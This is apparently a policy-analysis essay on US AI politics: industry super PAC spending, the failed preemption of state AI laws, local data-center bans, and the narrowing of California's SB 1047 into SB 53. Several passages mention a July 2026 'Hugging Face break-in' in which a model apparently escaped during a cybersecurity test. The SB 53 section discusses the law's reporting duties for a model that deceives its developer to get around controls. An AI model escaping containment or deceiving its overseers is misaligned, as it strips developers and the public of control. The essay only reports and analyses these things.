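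None of this rules out a backlash. Andrews evidently thought the data-center money was worth attacking, and on the same night voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. But a backlash against the industry and a strong Democratic year would produce similar results in these races, and eight cases are too few to tell them apart. A better test would compare similar Republicans with and without AI money. If those with it did consistently worse, that would be some evidence that the money hurt them, although the networks don't choose candidates at random.

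In an October interview with Politico, a month before the election, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. According to ИноСМИ's *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026), a Russian translation of the interview, he understood why people felt so negatively about AI, doubted that political spending would improve their opinion, and thought the industry should address the problems that really worried them.

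Altman's admission is notable because OpenAI's president was one of Leading the Future's largest donors. But Altman was talking about public opinion, and super PACs whose ads barely mention AI are not trying to change that. He also had reasons to criticize the spending, since he was distancing OpenAI from its investors and presenting the company as a supporter of stricter rules. Even if the spending failed to change public opinion, it could have achieved what the investors wanted by making politicians more cautious.

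### Politicians who never become targets

Deterrence is the hardest part of the method to evaluate because the people it works on don't appear in the results. If a legislator reads about the $8.1 million spent against Bores and quietly drops a bill, no super PAC spends money on that legislator's race, so trackers have no spending to record. The spending against Bores comes to about $15,000 for each of the 535 members of Congress it might deter.

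The warning can work even on legislators who expect to win. An attack of that size would force most candidates to spend months raising money to answer it, and many would rather drop one bill on a subject few voters rank first. Legislators may also misjudge the risk. Leading the Future attacked very few people, but someone thinking of writing the next RAISE Act would resemble Bores much more closely than the average member of Congress does.

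However, recent examples are less frightening to politicians. Brown, whose 2024 defeat established Fairshake's reputation, won in 2026 despite opposition spending of more than four times what either AI network spent for or against Graham or Bores. Stratton also won. White argues that Fairshake's leverage depended on lawmakers' fear of it and that they now have much less to fear. Bores lost despite having more AI money behind him than against him, but the winner also wanted AI safety rules. A politician who looked closely at that race might conclude that supporting regulation attracts wealthy backers as well as wealthy opponents.

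Many won't look that closely, and Leading the Future can still afford another campaign like the one against Bores. It finished the cycle with just over $20 million in the bank, more than twice what it spent against him.

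## Whether industry money loses force when voters are watching

The earlier inequality gave industry's response, C, the same weight regardless of public attention. Political scientists who study business have mostly concluded that attention matters a great deal, and that companies get their way most easily on issues the public ignores. If they are right, growing public interest in AI should make industry money somewhat less effective. The fight over preempting state AI laws is a reasonable test because Congress, the president and federal agencies have all tried to override those laws, some much more visibly than others.

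### How companies win when few people are watching

*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011) studies who writes the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. In a hostile takeover, a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Many people can lose their jobs as a result, but voters seldom think about takeover law, so political parties mostly left it to organized managers. Culpepper attributes the managers' influence to their lobbying capacity and the deference of legislators, "not campaign donations."

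Legislators have reason to defer to managers on takeover law. The subject is technical, and a legislator who spent months learning it would win almost no votes by doing so. Managers already know it and are happy to help. Culpepper argues that as long as voters and the press don't care, politicians have no good reason to obstruct what managers want. Once the subject is in the news, an opponent can ask why the legislator let companies write the law. *Quiet Politics and the power of business* (Morgan and Ibsen, 2021) quotes Culpepper's summary: "business power goes down as political salience goes up."

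Suppose a company's advertising is worth 2,000 votes to a legislator, who would lose 10,000 votes by siding with the company if every voter knew about it. If a tenth of voters know, the legislator loses only 1,000 votes and sides with the company. If three-tenths know, the loss is 3,000 and the legislator sides against it. The break-even point is a fifth. Doubling the value of the advertising raises that point to two-fifths, so money can still sway the legislator when more voters are watching, but the company needs more of it. If voters agree with the company, the legislator loses no votes by siding with it, however many are watching.

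### Who wins in Congress

That last condition is important in Smith's *American Business and Political Power*, a study of American lawmaking since the Second World War. According to American Affairs, Smith examined well over two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, a leading business lobby, took a position. The Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. Smith argues that this is because the issues that unite business, such as tax rates and air pollution, also get the most press coverage. The whole Chamber would rarely take up a clause that helps one company, so the study covers few of the quiet deals that interest Culpepper.

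Frank Baumgartner and four other political scientists took a wider sample for *Lobbying and Policy Change*. *Advocacy Behavior and Conflict Expansion in Policy Debates* (Hojnacki, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2008) describes the method. The researchers picked registered lobbying organizations at random and asked each what it had worked on most recently, which gave them 98 issues. They interviewed more than 300 advocates and officials between 1999 and 2002, identified 214 sides, and followed each issue to see who got what they wanted.

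Resources explained less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts. Whether a side was defending existing policy mattered far more. Seven in ten defenders got everything they wanted within two years, compared with fewer than one in five challengers, although the two groups had similar money, staff and membership.

This is weaker evidence against the power of money than it looks. Wealthy groups may have shaped the existing policy years earlier, in which case they only have to defend it. The Cato Institute's review of the book also points out that money buys a place in the debate, and that the concerns of poor people rarely reach the congressional agenda.

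Ken Kollman's *Outside Lobbying* (1998) examines how interest groups get members of the public to put pressure on officials, such as through letters, calls or rallies. This is the main tactic available to industry's opponents. Kollman interviewed dozens of interest-group leaders in Washington and compared their tactics with opinion polls. Such campaigns can show officials that voters already care, or they can make more voters care. Kollman found them most useful to groups whose position was already popular, since it is hard to get many people to call in support of something most people dislike. Safety advocates have a popular position on an issue voters pay little attention to, so the tactic should suit them unusually well.

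### Attention that fades, and companies that campaign

*Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) argues that the public has limited attention, so voters can discipline politicians on only a few issues at a time. Voters may also stop watching before officials have settled the details. Culpepper notes that governments often hand this work to expert committees, and that companies appoint many of the members. The White House Accord carries this risk because the companies signed it when AI was constantly in the news but will settle its minimum standards later.

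Companies have also learned to campaign in public. When Switzerland voted on an inheritance tax, business associations united against it and said it would kill small and medium-sized firms. The press repeated the claim, which helped turn opinion against the tax. This doesn't always work, and Swiss business lost other popular votes on immigration and executive pay. The AI industry's favorite public argument, competition with China, has so far polled rather poorly.

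Public attention can also divide companies. Culpepper describes how, once David Cameron's government had clearly decided to impose reforms, Britain's large banks stopped defending their common interests and each fought over its own problems. AI companies were divided before the public took much interest, as the spending by Anthropic and Leading the Future's donors shows.

### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

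In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's tax and spending package. It was a nearly pure case of quiet politics, because large technology companies had lobbied for the ban and few people outside Washington noticed it. The House passed the package on May 22 by 215 votes to 214, without a separate vote on the AI clause. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she had not known about the clause and would have voted against the bill because of it. With a margin of one, her vote could have defeated the package.

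The Senate took several more weeks, and opposition grew in that time. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had already written to Congress against the ban, and 17 Republican governors did the same in late June. Child-safety groups, safety advocates, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the populist broadcaster Steve Bannon also opposed it. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the ban's main backer, tied it to federal broadband money so that it would qualify for a budget bill.

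Cruz then made a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, which has a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. The deal would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted some laws on children's safety and on people's voices and likenesses. Blackburn abandoned it about a day later and moved to remove the ban. In the early hours of July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it.

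### Why the Senate voted 99 to 1

The margin exaggerates how much senators disliked the ban. Cruz himself voted to remove it. Once the deal had collapsed, the ban's supporters were going to lose and had little reason to go on record for it. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat opposed the ban, four Republicans were enough to defeat it. Explaining the defeat therefore requires knowing what moved those few.

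The ban would have taken power from governors and attorneys general and put their broadband money at risk, which explains why so many Republicans outside Congress objected to a Republican bill. But a five-year ban would also have taken power from the states, and Blackburn was briefly willing to accept one.

Concern for children and performers fits Blackburn's behavior better. She left the deal after critics argued that its exemptions were too weak to protect the laws they were supposed to cover. *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, describes her March 2026 proposal for a single federal rulebook with protections for children and creators. She still rejected "AI amnesty," but she wanted to replace the patchwork of state laws. So she had objected much more to the terms of the 2025 ban than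 to preemption itself.

Republican populists probably made it safer for senators to oppose the White House's AI advisers. A senator who followed Bannon, Greene or Josh Hawley could do so without looking like a Democrat. The populists' effect is hard to separate from that of the child-safety groups, because both attacked large technology companies over many of the same issues.

Pressure from ordinary voters is the weakest explanation. Most public argument about the package concerned taxes and Medicaid, and a voter could have followed it closely without hearing about AI. Many organizations had joined the fight, but the issue's salience was still low. Hojnacki and colleagues warn against confusing the number of participants with salience. In their sample, a proposal to fund hearing tests for newborns had 29 major participants and no active opponents. The dispute over storing nuclear waste at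 Yucca Mountain had only eight major participants, yet it became an issue in two presidential campaigns.

The vote therefore supports Schattschneider more strongly than Culpepper. Newcomers rescued the weaker side, even though most of them had never worried about losing control of AI. The most influential were officials with their own standing and expertise, who could contradict the companies whether or not the public was watching.

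### The defense bill and the executive order

Leading the Future launched the month after the vote. In November 2025 House leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. This attempt was more visible from the start because Trump publicly asked for it. Attorneys general, several Republican governors and populists objected again, along with most Democrats. The leaders gave up in early December, even though industry had added a great deal of money and gained the president's open support since July.

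Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on December 11 that is described in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order directed the attorney general to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. It was front-page news, but it didn't need a vote, so opponents couldn't defeat it in one. However, the order didn't repeal any state laws, and Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that a president has no authority to eliminate them.

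After the order, the administration pressured individual states, made a proposal to Congress and put forward a new legal theory. The table draws on the same article and on Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The table's judgments of visibility are rough.

| Step in 2026 | Visibility | Opponents | Result by late November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter against a frontier AI bill in Utah | Low | The sponsor, Doug Fiefia, a Republican | The bill died in the state Senate |
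| Justice Department suit over Colorado's AI Act | Moderate | EPIC criticized the state's rewrite | Colorado adopted a weaker law in May, before any ruling |
| White House framework for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, March | High in Washington | EPIC and others | No statute |
| Federal Trade Commission statement that some state laws are "impliedly preempted," July | Low | EPIC | Still a proposal |

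The administration did best in Utah and Colorado, away from the national audience and without a vote in Congress. Culpepper's theory predicts this, but two cases are weak evidence, and Colorado is a doubtful one because it might have weakened its AI Act without Washington's involvement. Governor Jared Polis had misgivings about the law when he signed it in 2024, the state had already delayed it once, and Elon Musk's company xAI was suing over it.

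In Utah the success had a cost, since Fiefia then unseated a sitting state senator and became a better-known opponent.

### From a three-year ban to a federal floor

Congress returned to preemption in June 2026, this time with safety rules attached. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that a leading House Democrat had undercut the draft within a week, and describes a party split between compromise and more sweeping rules.

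The sponsors then spent seven weeks collecting objections and narrowed the preemption, according to a statement published by Capitol Releases. The new version, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding obligations for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. State laws on children, on companies that use AI and on the government's own purchases would remain in force.

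In return, the largest developers would have to publish safety plans, undergo independent audits and report critical incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. A summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) also describes an emergency power to restrict a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. These terms are close to what many safety advocates had been asking for, and they came largely out of negotiation with organized groups.

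In September, after the break-in at Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation, attention to AI was higher than ever. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress passed safeguards (CBS News, 2026, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*).

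None of it produced a law. Gold (2026) reports in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that senators couldn't agree on how far to go, even on the bill most likely to pass that year. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) adds that Trump still opposed regulation.

Democrats won control of the House in the November elections, starting in January 2027. On November 19 Trahan published a new outline of the FRONTIER Act that calls for "floor preemption," which would set minimum federal rules and let states keep stricter ones. In eighteen months the main proposal in Congress had gone from banning state AI laws for a decade to protecting the strongest of them, but Congress had passed no law of either kind.

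By late November, Senate Democrats were debating how to set guardrails on AI quickly, and one senator had proposed a select committee (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026). Any bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono expects the threat of a veto to push Congress toward lighter rules.

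### Blocking a bad rule and passing a good one

Opponents of preemption won every important contest in Congress after the House vote of May 2025, while supporters of binding safeguards won none, even in September 2026. The same pattern could have appeared if public attention had no effect, so it doesn't show that attention helps to block laws but not to pass them. Safety advocates were defending existing policy when they fought preemption and challenging it when they asked for new rules. Hojnacki and colleagues found that defenders of existing policy usually win, whoever they are, so the failure of preemption is not very surprising.

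Defenders also have an easier job. About 45% of the defending sides in that study used only negative arguments, since they could raise doubts about a proposal without offering an alternative. The July 2025 coalition only had to agree that the ban was bad, whereas senators in September 2026 had to agree on what a developer must do, and their talks stalled over that question.

Attention does solve one problem for challengers. More than a third of them told the researchers that a lack of interest or support had hurt their chances, compared with 17% of defenders. Interest in AI was high in September 2026, and the remaining obstacles were disagreement over the content, leaders who controlled the schedule and a hostile president.

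Some evidence suggests that public attention had an effect of its own. The ban passed the House when hardly anyone had noticed it and failed in the Senate once many people had. However, senators could vote on the ban separately, while House members had to accept or reject the whole package. The change in Trahan's bill also suggests that attention mattered, because an advantage for existing policy can't explain why the terms on offer improved. But Democrats won the House in an election in which few voters ranked AI first, so the improvement may have had more to do with other issues, such as grocery prices.

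If public attention halves the value of industry money, industry's response in the earlier example falls from 50 units to an effective 25. The whole anti-industry camp then has 31% of the total strength instead of 28%, which helps it block a bill. The advocates' own agenda has 9.8% instead of 8.8%, still just short of the 10% they started with. They would break even if attention cut the value of industry's spending by three-fifths.

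## What data-center opponents, workers and parents want from AI policy

Many people joined the dispute over AI in 2025 and 2026 because of a specific grievance, such as an electricity bill or a chatbot that had harmed a child. How much safety advocates gain from their arrival depends on q, the share of anti-industry pressure that serves the advocates' proposals. q looks low for most of the newcomers' demands. The main exceptions are a moratorium bill from the left and some proposals from populist conservatives.

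### Residents near data centers

Residents have won more votes than any other group of newcomers. They worry about energy bills, land use and local control, according to *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026). Some of the opposition is older than the AI boom. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) credits Black environmental organizers with years of earlier work on the same fight.

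In April 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, passed the country's first referendum against data centers by roughly two to one (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*). Voters in Monterey Park, California, later approved a permanent ban by 10,321 to 1,362. Its stated aims were to protect air, drinking water, public health and utility rates, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

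On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local data-center measures, and 40 of the results were restrictive. Voters approved 27 measures restricting data centers and rejected 13 that favored them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*).

| Measure | Voters' decision | Number | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | Approved | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
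| Partial ban, for example on large sites only | Approved | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Six-month moratorium | Approved | 3 | Maine |
| Zoning rules | Approved | 2 | Adams County, Ohio |
| Voter approval for certain large projects | Approved | 2 | Grove City, Ohio; Janesville, Wisconsin |
| Financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | Approved | 1 | Perry, Ohio |
| Advisory statement against data centers | Approved | 2 | Illinois |
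| Advisory statement in favor | Rejected | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio |
| Rezoning of land for industry | Rejected | 4 | Wilmington, Ohio |
| Permission to build in a particular area | Rejected | 1 | Boulder City, Nevada |
| Terms for negotiating with a developer | Rejected | 1 | Ashville, Ohio |

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. Nine of the 40 restrictive results were only advisory, while 20 banned or paused at least some construction. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five Ohio towns with outright bans. Bonatesta, who counts a ban with narrow exceptions as partial, lists three.

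The results are good evidence that residents will act on their opinions. *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026) reported in September that 31 of the 38 measures then listed for the year had come from citizens' petitions, for which people had collected signatures. The same fights have led to recall elections against local officials, which *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) tracks for a lobbying firm. However, none of the 41 measures dealt with how a developer trains or tests a model.

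### Where the computing goes when a town says no

Voters in Sunbury, Ohio, banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. Before the election, EconoTimes' *U.S. Voters Weigh 41 Local Measures That Could Limit Data Center Growth* (2026) reported that the measure could endanger a $2 billion project planned by Amazon.

Amazon's easiest option is to build somewhere else, which could include another state or country. The 41 measures covered only 38 jurisdictions nationwide, and Ohio alone already has more than 200 working data centers. Getting new land, permits and a grid connection might take a year or more.

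In the meantime, an AI developer that rents computing from Amazon, as Anthropic does, might have slightly less of it than planned. It would then have to cut training, research experiments, service to customers or safety testing. Competition gives it a strong reason to protect the training of its next model. Safety testing brings in no revenue, so a shortage could even reduce it. Sunbury's ban doesn't determine which of these the developer cuts. Most likely, the developer would train the same model somewhere else and test it no better.

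Many local bans together could delay a developer, though by less than one might expect. If a developer's computing capacity would multiply by g each year, and bans remove a fraction f of it, the developer reaches any given capacity later by

t = ln(1 / (1 − f)) / ln g

where t is in years. Suppose capacity triples each year, so g = 3. If bans remove a tenth of it, the delay is about 0.1 years, or five weeks. If they remove half, it is about seven and a half months. That much extra time could be valuable if researchers used it to improve safety tests, but a zoning rule gives nobody an obligation to do so.

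Local bans on data centers leave the risk of an AI catastrophe roughly unchanged. They could raise it slightly if they pushed training into countries with weaker security or oversight, but one town's ban is too small to have much effect.

### State and federal moratoriums

A statewide ban is harder to avoid, but a developer can still move to another state. As of June 2026, 14 states had considered one, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026). Maine's legislature was the first to pass a ban, which would have covered data centers rated above 20 megawatts until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April because it would have disrupted jobs at a project underway (Reuters, *Factbox-A dozen US states weigh data center curbs; Maine governor vetoes bill*, 2026).

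In July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order imposing the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers. The legislature had already passed a bill that would pause state permits for sites of 20 megawatts or more for one year (Davis Polk, *New York State enacts data center moratorium*, 2026). That bill was still awaiting Hochul's decision in early September, according to *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (Hughes, 2026).

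New York's data center moratorium pauses discretionary permits while officials study energy demand, water, air quality, noise and the effects on disadvantaged communities, according to Jones Day's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026). That summary mentions no provisions about AI models. New York also had hardly any data centers before the order, according to the headline of Izaguirre (2026), *New York, a state without nearly any data centers, becomes first*. The order may have mattered a good deal to people living near proposed sites, but it probably did little to slow frontier AI.

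The federal proposal is very different. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced it in March 2026, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June. Sanders's office said it would slow AI development "to give democracy a chance to catch up," in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers nationwide until Congress had passed laws to ensure three things:

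- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, to make sure they do not threaten workers' well-being, civil rights or "the future of humanity."
- Workers share in the economic gains, and policies are in place to prevent AI from displacing them.
- New data centers don't raise electricity bills or harm the environment, get no subsidies, create union jobs, and need the consent of affected communities.

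One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. The bill would meanwhile ban exports of computing hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws, which would make it harder for companies to move abroad.

This bill could lower the risk of catastrophe. Federal approval before release is close to the licensing that some advocates proposed in 2023. A long freeze would also matter more than scattered local bans. In the tripling example, a two-year freeze would leave a developer with a ninth of its planned capacity.

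But developers could keep training in existing data centers, and could take computing power from customers. Countries that make their own AI chips could keep building. Approval before release would also come too late for some dangers, such as the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test.

In March, WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) called the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber. Its prospects have improved somewhat since Democrats won both chambers, though President Trump could still veto it. On November 17, a group of current and incoming House Democrats urged Congress to pass it at an event hosted by the environmental group Food & Water Watch. Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican, called for a moratorium the same month.

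### Workers and artists

Unions want limits on automated firing and surveillance, protection against replacement, and a share of the profits from AI. The AFL-CIO, the main American federation of unions, represents nearly 15 million workers, far more than any AI safety group does. Even so, in 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed California's No Robo Bosses Act, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire someone.

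A law like that would leave catastrophic risk unchanged, because it governs how employers use AI, not how developers build it. The help for workers that Anton Leicht discussed with ChinaTalk would also leave that risk unchanged. Leicht tentatively favored subsidies for hiring young white-collar workers and wanted to correct a tax code that favors spending on AI over paying people. Politicians have so far shown little interest in compensating workers. In the parliamentary speeches studied in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, compensation made up only 2.3% of the responses members proposed to AI's effects on work, compared with 21.8% for regulation and restriction.

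A few labor demands overlap with those of AI safety advocates. Unions have long wanted protection for whistleblowers, and SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers. National Nurses United also backed the October walkout for a freeze on AI. A freeze would lower the risk of catastrophe if developers everywhere obeyed it, but unions demand one much less often than they demand job protection.

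Artists and writers want companies to ask permission and pay before copying their work, voices or faces. SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union, has about 160,000 members, many of whom can attract much more publicity than a typical policy researcher. Authors won the largest sum when Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate sites. The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but not its models.

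That is a lot of money for authors but a modest expense for a company of Anthropic's size. Payment for training data might even favor the richest developers, which can afford licenses that smaller rivals can't. Such payment probably has almost no effect on catastrophic risk.

### Parents and conservatives

Parents and child-safety groups want age checks, parental controls and the right to sue when a chatbot harms a child. They have allies in both parties. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general warned AI companies about how they treat children, and a year later California passed Adam's Law.

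Such laws mostly concern what a released chatbot says to a young user, so they would do nothing to contain a model that escapes during a test. Liability could help indirectly, because a company that has to pay for foreseeable harm has a reason to look for it before release. Legislators could later extend the principle to larger harms, but it is uncertain whether they would.

Religious and populist conservatives have a wider range of complaints, including threats to human dignity, families and jobs, and the power of large technology companies. Some of their demands are close to those of safety advocates. In October 2025 the broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it was safe. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI,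 also signed. The statement eventually gathered more than 100,000 signatures, and Sanders's moratorium bill quotes it.

A ban like that would lower the risk if governments could enforce it. A more modest bill from Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal might also lower it. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would make developers submit their most advanced systems to the Energy Department for evaluation before deployment. Hawley also opened an investigation into OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in and asked experts who is liable "when AI goes rogue," according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). The populists' most concrete victory came in July 2025, when they helped defeat the proposed ban on state AI laws.

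### Whether the newcomers lend power or take over the agenda

Some supporters of a broad coalition argue that newcomers bring power that safety advocates can't get otherwise. The federal moratorium bill fits this view well because it would make AI companies accept federal approval of their products before building the data centers they badly want. Residents supply the pressure for the bill, which would give safety advocates a safeguard that Congress has never been willing to pass on its own.

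The bill also has influential supporters, including Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee, which controls how bills reach the floor, and Chellie Pingree, who is in line to chair an appropriations subcommittee (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026).

The opposing view is that the newcomers will decide which issues the conflict is about, and catastrophic risk won't be one of them. Pingree's reasons for a moratorium were energy prices, the grid, air and water pollution, and public health. Much of the other legislation has the same focus. Hawley and Blumenthal's GRID Act would make data centers bring their own power supply so that households don't pay for it. Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia proposed a statewide moratorium with exemptions for projects that don't raise bills, pollute, make excessive noise or depend on secret deals. A company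 could meet those conditions and still train a dangerous model without testing it.

Several states have already passed narrower laws. ION Analytics reports that Oklahoma and Tennessee now require large data centers to cover certain utility costs, and that Arizona has suspended data-center tax credits for three years. Even Trump said he would have signed a Republican bill that made technology companies pay for their own power, but Democrats blocked it in the Senate. A frontier developer gives up much less by paying more for electricity than by letting the government decide whether it may release a model.

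There is less evidence that the newcomers' demands have displaced frontier safeguards. In the fall of 2025, Newsom signed SB 53 but vetoed the unions' bill and a major children's chatbot bill. New York adopted the RAISE Act before a data-center moratorium. Displacement is a greater risk in Congress, which doesn't have time for every AI proposal, but the FRONTIER Act would provide for audits of large developers and leave room for state laws on children.

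If safety advocates lose, it will more likely be because data-center opponents settle separately with the companies. If Democrats negotiate over the moratorium in 2027, companies will probably offer to pay for power and give towns more say, while resisting a requirement that the federal government approve their models. Many residents who signed petitions could accept that offer and believe they had won.

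## How technical safety proposals lose precision in public politics

California and New York both weakened their frontier AI bills before they became law. Most of the cuts came from negotiations with industry, but misleading public arguments caused some. Safety advocates who fear that a wide public conflict will ruin a careful proposal also have to consider how much of it can be lost when the conflict stays narrow.

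A rule can become less precise without becoming weaker, that is, without demanding less of companies. A ban on all AI would be strong but imprecise, and a law with exact definitions is still weak if the fine for breaking it is tiny.

### What California's law covers

SB 53 has two tiers of requirements. A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the company and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it must also publish a safety plan, follow it and summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk. Under the text in AGORA, operations spent on later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the threshold, so a developer can't stay below it by splitting training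 into stages.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form. The law doesn't require an outside audit of a company's safety plan. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

Which incidents a company must report depends on a few words. It must report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, or a loss of control over a model only if the incident leads to death or injury. It must report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls even if no one is injured, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to elicit it.

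OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, which happened during a cybersecurity test and caused no reported injuries. An earlier draft of New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, would probably have required a report. It covered critical failures of technical controls and autonomous behavior that no user had requested, if they gave evidence of increased risk.

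### How one number changes who is covered

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The four developers in this table are invented.

| Developer | Operations | Training cost | Annual revenue | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading lab | 5 × 10^26 | $500 million | $10 billion | Covered | Full duties |
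| Startup | 2 × 10^26 | $200 million | $50 million | Covered | Basic duties |
| Budget lab | 2 × 10^26 | $80 million | $300 million | Not covered | Basic duties |
| Efficient giant | 8 × 10^25 | $80 million | $10 billion | Not covered | Not covered |

The startup would have had to meet all of SB 1047's requirements, but SB 53 doesn't even require it to have a safety plan. The budget lab used as much computing as the startup but trained its model later, after prices had fallen, so SB 1047 would not have covered it. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the revenue threshold at $100 million, which would have given the budget lab full duties. Neither bill covers the efficient giant, though it would have full duties under SB 53 if California used 10^25 operations, the default threshold in the European Union's AI Act.

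The definition of harm works the same way. A cyberattack that did $700 million of damage to a power grid would have exceeded SB 1047's $500 million threshold, but it would fall short of SB 53's $1 billion threshold unless it also killed or seriously injured more than 50 people.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced both bills. SB 1047 would have made developers hire outside auditors, maintain the ability to shut down their models, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An early version would have let the state sue a company over inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred.

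In July 2024, Anthropic (2024) asked for major changes to California's SB 1047. It wanted the state to require a safety plan without dictating its contents. Before a catastrophe, the state would act mainly when a company failed to publish or follow its plan, or lied about it. If a catastrophe occurred, a poor plan would make the developer more likely to be liable. Wiener, the bill's author, accepted many of the changes in August. In a second letter, Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as halfway between its own version and the original, and said the benefits now probably outweighed the costs.

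Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, objecting in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that it covered only the most expensive, large-scale models and could give the public "a false sense of security." A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same computing threshold and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with high revenue. He had probably objected less to the threshold than to what SB 1047 required of the companies above it.

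The main changes below come from Anthropic's letters, Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Calvin worked for one of SB 1047's sponsors at the time.

| Change | When | Who asked for it |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped: penalties for violations that cause no harm or imminent threat | August 2024 | Anthropic |
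| Dropped: the Frontier Model Division, a new regulator | August 2024 | Anthropic and others worried about its powers or overhead |
| Dropped: uniform prices for computing | August 2024 | Startups and larger companies, including Anthropic |
| Softened: "reasonable assurance" of safety became "reasonable care" | August 2024 | Critics who said developers would have to prove safety |
| Added: binding rules for auditors | August 2024 | Not stated |
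| Left out of the new bill: shutdown capability and limits on release | 2025 | SB 53 followed a narrower report by the governor's working group |
| Dropped: outside audits from 2030 | 2025 | Opponents of SB 53 |
| Reduced: maximum penalty, from $10 million to $1 million | 2025 | Opponents of SB 53 |
| Dropped: whistleblower protection for contractors | 2025 | Opponents of SB 53; Anthropic had asked for this in 2024 |
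| Added: transparency reports for new models | 2025 | The working group |
| Kept: plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster | Both years | Not stated |

In 2024, Anthropic also asked for 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident. SB 1047 kept the 72-hour deadline, but SB 53 allows 15 days.

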